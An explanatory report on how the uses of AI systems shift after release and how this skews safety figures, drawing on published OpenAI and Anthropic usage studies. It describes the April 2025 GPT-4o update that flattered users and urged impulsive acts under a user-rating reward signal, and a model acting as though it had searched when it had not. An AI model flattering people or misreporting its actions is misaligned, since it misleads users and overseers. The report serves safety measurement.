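# How the uses of AI systems change after release, and what this does to safety measurement

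## What is a usage mix, and in what ways can it change?

A general-purpose AI system is software that can do many kinds of tasks for many kinds of people. It answers questions, drafts letters, writes computer code and, increasingly, operates other software for the user. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Each is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that the developer fixes in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed scientific review, distinguishes the model from the system, which combines a model with other components, such as a chat window or a search tool.

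Developers test a model for safety before they offer it to users. They might count how often it gives instructions for a weapon or claims to have done something it did not do. After release, what people use the model for changes over time. Later customers bring different problems from earlier ones, the developer connects the model to email and files, and somebody discovers a use the developer did not expect. All of this can happen while the model stays the same, so a safety figure that was right at release can be wrong six months later. Splitting the figure into parts helps show how.

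### Shares and rates

A careful driver has few accidents per mile on motorways and more in city traffic. If she starts doing more of her driving in the city, her accidents per mile go up, even though she drives as well as before in the same car. A stratum is a category of use that an assessor treats as one group when counting failures. Motorway miles and city miles are two strata of her driving. For an AI system, a stratum is defined by who asks for what, through which product and with which tools. The usage mix is the share of all use that falls into each stratum at a given time. The failure rate is the share of uses in a stratum in which a defined kind of failure occurs. Usage drift is a change in the mix after release, whether or not the model changes too.

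Software engineers know the usage mix as the operational profile, an idea that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits to work by Musa in 1993. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies it to chatbots. Two people can run the same program and meet different failure rates, because one of them often gives it the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. Zhao's formula runs through every possible request and adds up the frequencies of those that fail. Nobody can list every request to a chatbot, so in practice an assessor groups them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), for instance, divides use into separate subdomains of roughly uniform difficulty and estimates the share of each from a usage log. With n groups, the overall failure rate R is

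R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

where w is a stratum's share of use, r is its failure rate, and the shares add up to 1.

The share of each use can affect how often a system fails more than the number of faults does. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2.

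Something similar holds for language models. In an earlier evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first set nine times out of ten would see about 87% correct answers; a user with the opposite habits would see about 59%. (Those two mixes are arithmetic on the published scores, and nobody has measured how many users have either habit.)

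Zhao writes about reliability, meaning whether a service does what its users require, and treats safety as a separate matter with its own analysis of hazards. The sum also applies to safety as long as "failure" means one defined unsafe outcome at a time. A total that combines clumsy phrasing with advice on suicide methods means very little. Even a well-defined total can miss important changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a change confined to rare but consequential cases may matter while aggregate performance looks stable.

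### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people use an assistant for question answering, writing and coding, and one defined kind of failure occurs in 1, 2 and 4 of every 100,000 uses respectively. The table shows two alternative changes to the mix, with the model and these three failure rates held constant.

| | Question answering (rate 1) | Writing (rate 2) | Coding (rate 4) | New stratum (rate 100) | R per 100,000 |
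|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix at the time of the test | 70% | 25% | 5% | none | 1.4 |
| Coding grows | 50% | 25% | 25% | none | 2.0 |
| A new use appears | 66.5% | 23.75% | 4.75% | 5% | 6.3 |

The overall failure rate in the first row is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.4. When coding grows to a quarter of use, the same sum gives 2.0, an increase of more than 40%. A tester could have calculated this without running new tests, because the three failure rates were already known and only the shares had changed.

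In the third row, the new stratum takes 5% of use, the old strata shrink in proportion, and R becomes 0.95 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6.3. The new stratum now causes about four fifths of the failures (5 out of 6.33), and failures per million uses rise from 14 to 63. The tester who reported 1.4 made no mistake, but the original results don't include the new stratum's rate of 100 because nobody had a reason to measure it.

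A new use does not always raise R. If the system had failed only once in 100,000 uses in the new stratum, R would have fallen slightly, to 1.38. But the old test results are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether R has risen or fallen. How much can be inferred about an unmeasured rate is a separate statistical problem.

The invented rates are plausible in scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured real misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. In one type, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

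### Four kinds of change

In the simplest change, known strata gain or lose share, as coding did in the table. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), one of its periodic studies of what people do with Claude, found that the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of the use of its chat service than before. The share fell from 24% in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic considers this consistent with an ordinary adoption curve, in which early users favour a few valuable applications such as coding and later users bring a much wider range.

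Behaviour can also change within a stratum while its share stays the same, for example because conversations get longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against the safeguards. In the invented example, if longer conversations raised the failure rate of question answering from 1 to 3, R would double to 2.8 without any change in the shares.

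People also delegate more. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, carries out a task over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that, in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Product settings can also increase delegation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a new default that lets the agent work longer without asking permission.

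New strata also appeared in the use of Claude Code. Anthropic expected developers to use it for coding, and they did, but Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) reports that they soon used it "for almost everything else". VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* reproduces a list of uses from the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, which includes planning holidays, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive, monitoring plant growth and controlling an oven. A safety test written for a coding tool would probably not have covered a use like controlling an oven.

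Finally, the same model can reach people through a new product or tool. Anthropic's response to the oven owners and holiday planners was Cowork, which shares its foundations with Claude Code but suits people who do not program. The user gives Claude access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. If someone asks for help tidying a downloads folder, a chatbot gives advice, while Cowork can tidy the folder itself. This adds a risk of losing files, since Anthropic warns that Claude can delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret an instruction. People also use Cowork for different work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, 33.4% were for business processes and operations and only 8.7% were for software development.

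Smaller additions can have this effect too. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how memory that persists between sessions can change a model's behaviour after the model has passed its safety evaluation, even though its parameters stay the same. For the same reason, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing the whole configuration that users will get, including default memory settings and standing instructions.

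How a change is classified depends partly on how finely the assessor divides usage into strata. If long conversations have their own stratum, then an increase in conversation length is just a shift in shares. Dividing usage more finely hides less variation, but leaves fewer cases in each stratum from which to estimate a rate. No stratum is ever quite uniform. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

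For any given set of strata, though, the change in the overall rate splits exactly into two sums. With a prime marking the later values,

R′ − R = Σ (w′ − w)·r + Σ w′·(r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of people moving between strata, and the second is the effect of failure rates changing within strata. A new stratum enters the first sum with w = 0, and a test could have measured its r before release if someone had thought to run it.

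### Telling a change in use from a change in the model

When a developer replaces a model with a new version, the failure rates can change even if every user carries on as before. Zhao separates changes in the service, in its use and in the procedure that judges failures, because each undermines a different part of the evidence. After a change of model, the failure rates need measuring again, but the old usage shares may still be accurate. If use shifts between known strata, the shares need measuring again, while the old failure rates may still be accurate. A new product such as Cowork changes both the use and the service, even if it runs the same model that was tested, because Zhao counts standing instructions and permissions as part of the service.

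Changes in usage are harder to separate from changes in the service with real data. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied during the deployment of a single GPT-5-series model with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category of misbehaviour, the variation within one model's deployment was larger, but among the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also updated the standing instructions during these deployments, so an unknown part of the variation within them came from the service. This weakens the study's evidence that usage drift can matter as much as a new model.

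The measured usage mix can also shift because the software that labels uses has changed. Anthropic saw the shares of Cowork use shift around 11 May 2026, in a pattern that fitted a change in its labelling software better than a change in what users were doing. It based its published figures only on the weeks after the shift.

### Why a general-purpose model has no envelope

An operating envelope is the stated range of conditions within which somebody has shown a system to be safe. A ladder's maximum load and the weight range for a child's car seat are simpler limits of the same kind.

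Aircraft have the most thorough operating limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the certification rules for large aeroplanes. The series of rules that begins with *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* requires the manufacturer to set limits for speed, weight and centre of gravity, a minimum crew, the permitted kinds of operation, and the extremes of temperature and altitude. The permitted temperatures and altitudes extend only to the extremes at which the manufacturer showed that the aeroplane complies with the rules. Some types of aeroplane are approved for only part of the range of icing conditions. Their crews may not intentionally fly into icing outside that part, and must leave all icing conditions if they encounter it. *CS 25.1501 General* requires that the crew have access to these limits.

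No such document exists for a general-purpose model, and Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without one the risks of these models are "intractable" to evaluate, because they have too many possible applications. She compares this with type certification, in which a regulator approves one aircraft design against specific requirements. There is no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Self-driving cars do have something like an envelope, the operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which the car should work properly. The domain has to reflect, for example, that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. Khlaaf proposes writing such a domain for AI systems and assessing the risks of each intended application separately.

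This seems workable where somebody controls the application. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support assistant that handles billing disputes for a known group of customers. Before accepting it, a company would have to show with 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations (the threshold is hypothetical). ChatGPT could use the same model as that assistant, but nobody decides in advance what ChatGPT's users will ask for. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* makes a related point about correctness.

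According to that 2026 analysis, which draws on policing, one can calculate a narrow system's accuracy on a task fixed in advance, but there is no settled standard for judging a general-purpose system's open-ended outputs.

An envelope would not replace the usage mix, because it defines which conditions are acceptable, while the mix records how often each one occurs. The closest thing general-purpose models have to an envelope is a result tied to a particular body of past use. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and they list reasons why later traffic may differ, including new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal changes.

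### Unanticipated use and misuse

Whether a developer foresaw a use and whether it permits that use are separate questions. The person who connected Claude Code to an oven broke no rule, as far as anyone has reported, unlike a pilot who deliberately exceeds the maximum operating speed. Anthropic went on to encourage Cowork's users to "try things you don't expect to work". OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that it could predict neither all the beneficial uses of its technology nor all the abuses. Laws that refer to a product's "intended purpose" have their own way of separating intended uses from unintended ones.

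Some abuse, on the other hand, is foreseeable. OpenAI had studied the use of language models for political influence operations for years before it looked back on the misuse of GPT-3, an early model, in *Language model safety and misuse*. By then, it had stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. For the purposes that were more common than expected, even a perfectly measured failure rate would have been weighted by the wrong share of use.

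## How has the use of AI systems changed since their release?

Most of the evidence on how use changes comes from the developers, because they hold the conversation records and outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a language model to sort samples of conversations into categories, without anyone reading what users wrote, and then publish the share of conversations in each category.

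### Work and private life in ChatGPT

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated that the share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, and used a classifier to label whether each message was likely to be part of someone's job. A request to rewrite an HR complaint counted as work, for example, but a question about whether ice reduces pimples did not.

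Daily work messages to ChatGPT still rose, from 213 million to 716 million, while non-work messages rose from 238 million to 1.9 billion. If the failure rate for each kind of message had stayed constant over that year, work messages would have produced more than three times as many failures, but a smaller share of the total. A safety team that looks only at shares could easily miss the increase.

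The share of non-work messages rose mainly because existing users changed what they did. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that the share rose within every group. Later groups sent a higher share than earlier ones, but the curve for people who had joined by mid-2024 stays very close to the curve for all users. Even a developer that knew in detail how people used its system in June 2024, and gained no new users, would have had an outdated picture of that use a year later.

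The topics also changed between July 2024 and July 2025. Writing fell from 36% of use to 24%, and technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to around 5%. Searching for information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at roughly 29%. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages over the period.

The sample covers only consumer accounts. It excludes people who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, users who had opted out of training on their messages, banned accounts and deleted conversations. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of economic value, but they make the sample less suitable for assessing safety, since an assessor would particularly want to count conversations from teenagers and banned users.

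### The spread of tasks in Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations to tasks in the Occupational Information Network, a catalogue of what workers in each job do, which the US Department of Labor supports. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in the week of 5 to 12 February 2026. For the later figure, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and from its programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to the model. Anthropic's January 2026 report describes the 24% as a slight increase on the previous edition, so the share has not fallen steadily over this short series.

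Use of Claude.ai looks more varied partly because programmers have moved some of its most repetitive tasks to other products. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, which carries the traffic from Claude Code.

In the API, Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. The ten most common tasks kept roughly the same share of API traffic between November and February, even though the API received much more coding work. A measure of task variety can therefore change with how software divides the work, as well as with what people want done.

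The other large change in Claude.ai was a shift from coursework to personal use. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic points to winter holidays in some countries and to a wave of sign-ups, beginning around February, that brought more casual users. If coursework had fallen by the same amount while work and personal use kept the same ratio to each other, personal use would have risen to 38%. So about three of the seven points could have come from the drop in coursework alone, without anyone having more personal conversations than before.

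Almost every task in the February sample had also appeared in an earlier one, and Anthropic saw far fewer new tasks than in its previous edition. This is some evidence that the growing variety came mostly from known strata, but it is weaker than it looks because the catalogue lists tasks from existing occupations. A use with no counterpart in any job would probably be classified under the nearest familiar task, so the assessor would not see a new stratum.

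### From conversation to delegation

When Anthropic introduced a new edition of the Index in June 2026, it said that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". A year earlier, most use of Claude had been conversation, but by June 2026 a growing share consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out with tools.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four exchanges, but each instruction from the user sets off around ten actions on average, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. In about 2% of sessions, the average is over 100. A classifier that listed the decisions in each session attributed about 70% of the planning decisions to the user, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out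 the plan. Someone who read only the messages would therefore see most of the planning but little of the execution, when an agent might make a mistake such as deleting the wrong file.

People also use AI in very different ways to produce the same kind of output. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Anthropic found that the requests behind these posts were similar. Over the longer exchange, the user has a dozen chances to notice an invented quotation and object to it, but with a single prompt, any check has to come from Claude or from whoever reads the result.

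Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully, and one third from a different mix of outputs. These correspond to changes within strata and changes in their shares, here for autonomy instead of failures. An assessor who sorted use by topic alone would see only the third that came from the different mix.

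The gap could exist because Claude Code users choose stronger models. 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time of the sample, compared with only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems right as a description of use, but it does not establish that Claude Code makes people delegate, because people who already want to hand over a whole job have good reason to choose Claude Code.

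OpenAI first released Codex, its counterpart to Claude Code, in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The paper also compares Codex with ChatGPT in three populations over the 28 days to 11 June. The table below has one column for people and one for output tokens, the word fragments that a model generates.

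| | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Among individual accounts, agents are either rare or make up a sixth of all use, depending on which column of the table is used. Both figures are valid, because the usage mix in the formula for the overall failure rate depends on what counts as one use. This choice makes a large difference for agents, since an hour of agent work might be one session, one message and a hundred actions. If failures occur per action, weighting by messages gives agents far too little weight. Johnston and colleagues conclude that counts of users, chats and messages may become less informative, and suggest tracking measures such as running time and the complexity of delegated tasks.

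They also tried to measure complexity directly by using a model to estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. The requests came from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allow training on their data. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

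Heavier use could explain some of this increase, because people who send more requests are more likely to send at least one big one. But if every request had the same small chance of being an eight-hour task, users would have needed to send roughly fourteen times as many requests to produce the second increase. A shift towards bigger tasks seems more likely, although the estimates of human time are rough and come from a model.

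Typical use is still fairly simple. In the week before 11 June, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two tasks running at once. Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The staff have no usage limits and plenty of help from coworkers. Johnston and colleagues treat them as a possible preview of other workplaces, not as representative of them.

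The Next Web cautions that no independent party has verified OpenAI's Codex figures. Anthropic's numbers also come from its own records. Some outside evidence points the same way. Anthropic cites a survey of 128,000 public software projects, which detected coding agents in an estimated 16–23% of them by the end of October 2025. A follow-up using the same method found rates more than twice as high among projects started later. Anyone can check public code for the signatures and configuration files that agents leave.

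Johnston and colleagues also summarise work on other products. In SWE-chat, a dataset of real sessions from open-source developers, users often correct their coding agents, and their work often differs from benchmark tests. Two studies by Perplexity, a rival that sells an AI search engine and agents, cover uses beyond programming. Early users of its browser agent used it to shop, study, plan travel and look for jobs. In a comparison of matched tasks, Perplexity's more autonomous product widened the range of things people attempted. This finding is the most relevant to safety tests, because it suggests that agents add new uses as well as changing how people carry out old ones.

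### New professional work

Programmers were the first large group to use agents, and what they ask for has already changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, use grew fastest in management, sales and law. Anthropic inferred occupations from clues such as legal filings or financial reports among the user's files, which was possible in about 70% of sessions.

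Law is the best example of how quickly a profession's use of AI can change. OpenAI's legal staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex reached about 20% of output tokens by early April and about 75% within another month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. In June, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens across Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. Tokens measure the volume of text, not its legal quality. Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the growth to the switch from chat to agents, which people use more intensively.

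Other organisations are far behind. Among firms with good job-title records, the average legal user generated only 1.9% of their tokens in Codex, yet Codex accounted for 17.6% of all the tokens that legal users generated. A few heavy users must have generated most of the Codex tokens. An assessor who surveyed lawyers at random might reasonably conclude that they hardly used agents, even though a sample of the text legal users generated would contain enough agent use to be worth testing. This work need not look like legal advice either. In explaining its categories, Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. The topic is programming, but a failure would cause legal harm.

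The share of API traffic that Anthropic classifies as automated trading and market operations at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. This category includes monitoring markets or positions, proposing specific investments and informing traders of market conditions. The share for automated sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, also at least doubled. Both shares may still be small, but API workflows usually involve less human supervision than chat, so a test of how Claude answers a saver's question about stocks would cover little of what these systems do.

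A user's job title is an unreliable guide to the stratum. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US users of ChatGPT and classed 16.8% of the work-related ones as belonging to an occupation other than the user's. For example, a small-business owner might use ChatGPT to review a contract. A lawyer would have a fair chance of noticing a poor answer about that contract, but the owner may not. The analysis is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether people do tasks from other occupations more often than they used to.

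### Why the mix changes

New users have different interests from long-standing ones. In February 2026, the newest Claude users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Typical tasks for newcomers included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party, while long-standing users were more likely to revise manuscripts or seek funding for a start-up. Anthropic warns that the comparison leaves out people who tried Claude a year earlier and gave up. The gap is also fairly small, since replacing all the year-old users with newcomers would raise personal use by only six percentage points.

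The population using ChatGPT has changed too. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first few months to 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. Some of those people will be new users and others will be existing users who write more, but the message shares do not separate them.

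Existing users also change how they use AI systems as they gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is cumulative, so if someone made one picture in November and never made another, picture-making still counts in their total in May. The figure is decent evidence that people try new uses, but much weaker evidence that they regularly use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks.

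The two companies' findings about experience can both be true because they come from different kinds of comparison. Chatterji and colleagues followed the same sign-up groups through time and found that people who stay with ChatGPT shift towards non-work use. Anthropic compared people with different lengths of experience in a single week and found that longer-term Claude users have fewer personal conversations than newcomers. Those longer-term users could be having more personal conversations than they once did and still have fewer than newcomers.

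New products bring in people who could not or would not use a model before. Over the past year, OpenAI released Codex apps for macOS and Windows, made Codex available to free and low-cost accounts, and updated it for office work. Use by non-developers grew faster than use by developers. However, the study labels users by what they were mostly doing in the month before 11 June 2026, so a programmer who had moved on to spreadsheets by then would count as a non-developer for the whole period. Some of the apparent growth in new users may therefore be existing users learning to use Codex for other work.

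Products also gain features that change how people work. Codex users can save instructions and tools for a repeated job as a "skill" and share it with colleagues. The share of weekly users who had used a skill in the previous week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Johnston and colleagues argue from differences between groups that adoption depends heavily on circumstances. Besides the model's abilities, access to files, managers' expectations and arrangements for reviewing the work all seem to matter.

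Image generation is the clearest example of a new capability changing what people use an AI system for. Multimedia rose from 2% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, with a large spike in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image generation. The share then fell but stayed well above its earlier level. New users and gradual learning are very unlikely to have caused such an abrupt change in one category. The effect of the next big image release, in April 2026, is less clear, because multimedia reached 7.8% of messages but OpenAI says the share had been rising all year.

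The causes of changes in use are usually harder to separate. Chatterji and colleagues found that every sign-up group sent more messages per person over time, and they attribute this both to better models and to users slowly discovering what existing models could already do. If the second explanation is even partly right, use would keep changing even if the model stayed the same.

### What cannot be compared

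Some changes in use follow the calendar and soon reverse. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each sampled seven days, while the June 2026 edition sampled every hour, which showed that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This weekly swing is about three quarters as large as the shift in ChatGPT use over a year. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample accounts for weekends, but not for tax deadlines or school holidays.

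The products and categories covered by these studies also change. The September 2025 edition of the Index added business use of the API, and the June 2026 edition combines chat with Cowork. The 42% for personal use in February and the later weekday and weekend figures therefore describe different sets of products. The June edition also introduced a classifier that sorts what each conversation produces into more than 30 types of output, so there are no earlier results to compare with these. OpenAI's 2025 study sorted messages into 24 categories, and its 2026 analysis of how users branch out used 53, so the number of "distinct tasks" counted for a user depends on which list is used.

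Comparisons between companies are even harder. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, while an earlier Anthropic paper put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues think the two services attract different users, but they also point out that the Claude figure counts only conversations with a possible link to an occupation, so the two percentages have different denominators.

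The biggest difficulty may be that use moves to products and accounts that the published data leave out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, excludes Codex and business accounts, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use. If people take their programming and office work to Codex, the share of work in these ChatGPT figures will fall, even if the same people are doing more work with OpenAI's models overall. Chatterji and colleagues suspected that a similar shift was behind the decline in technical help.

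Anthropic's data have comparable gaps. Its sample of Cowork sessions has a fixed hourly limit, so it underrepresents busy hours and Anthropic cannot use it to measure growth. Its study of Claude Code leaves out sessions that run through other companies' programming tools and those in which a program calls Claude without a conversation. Anthropic describes this non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity and has not yet developed a way to measure it.

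## What happened when people began to use chatbots for personal advice and companionship?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model agreed with people too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy can be especially harmful when people ask for advice about their own lives. OpenAI later admitted that this type of use had grown without becoming a focus of its safety work. It also described the checks it had run before release, which makes this the best-documented case of a type of use growing faster than the tests for it.

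### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had made several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in such an update, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals reward different qualities, such as correctness, safety or being liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

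The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Too much praise for a cover letter does little harm, but the same response to someone's plan to stop taking their medication could do a great deal.

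OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Expert testers | Staff impressions from extended use | Some felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
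| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the model |

The A/B test probably had roughly the right mix of uses, because it ran on real users with whatever problems they had that week, but it measured success poorly. A man who asks whether his wife is being unreasonable may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that says yes. The offline evaluations could have measured sycophancy directly, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users rather than people seeking personal advice.

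People at OpenAI knew about this kind of use. The company had research projects on emotional reliance, and in late 2024 its researchers and the MIT Media Lab, a university research centre, began a large study of emotional conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 automated classifiers for signs such as loneliness or dependence. By April 2025, OpenAI had ways to detect this use, but the research was not yet part of its release process, and new models did not have to pass a test based on these methods.

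OpenAI decided that good scores and happy users outweighed the testers' unease. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

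In its longer account, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier, but it gave no figures for this growth. The immediate cause of the failure was a change in the model, but the drift in usage meant that the change could harm more people. In the formula for the overall failure rate, the update raised the failure rate r in a stratum whose share of use w had been growing, and no release test tracked that r.

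### How large is the stratum?

Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships or personal reflection. Total messages grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, so if that share had stayed the same, the number of such messages would have risen from about 9 million a day to about 50 million. The category is narrower than "deeply personal advice", since a classifier might label a question about a frightening diagnosis as practical guidance or a search for information.

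Surveys give much higher figures. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of those who had (68%) used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used AI designed for companionship.

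These estimates differ mostly because some count messages and others count people. If someone sends fifty messages a week and one is about a divorce, only 2% of their messages are personal, but a survey would count them as a person who uses chatbots for personal advice. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difference within a single group of 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US, who were recruited for a trial. About four fifths had used AI for social purposes at some point, but relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

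Emotional and companionship use also varies by age and product. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a representative survey in which about three quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The 1.9% figure excludes users who said they were under 18, as well as companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which have tens of millions of monthly users. Within ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

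People can also come to use chatbots for companionship gradually. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with chatbots in two surveys about a year apart. Among the 331 who answered both surveys and still used chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This group excludes people who had lost interest, so the increase may not apply to everyone who tries a chatbot.

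### Rare conversations and long ones

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates for the most serious cases. The last column below applies these estimates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did the same for the first two rows.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
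|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
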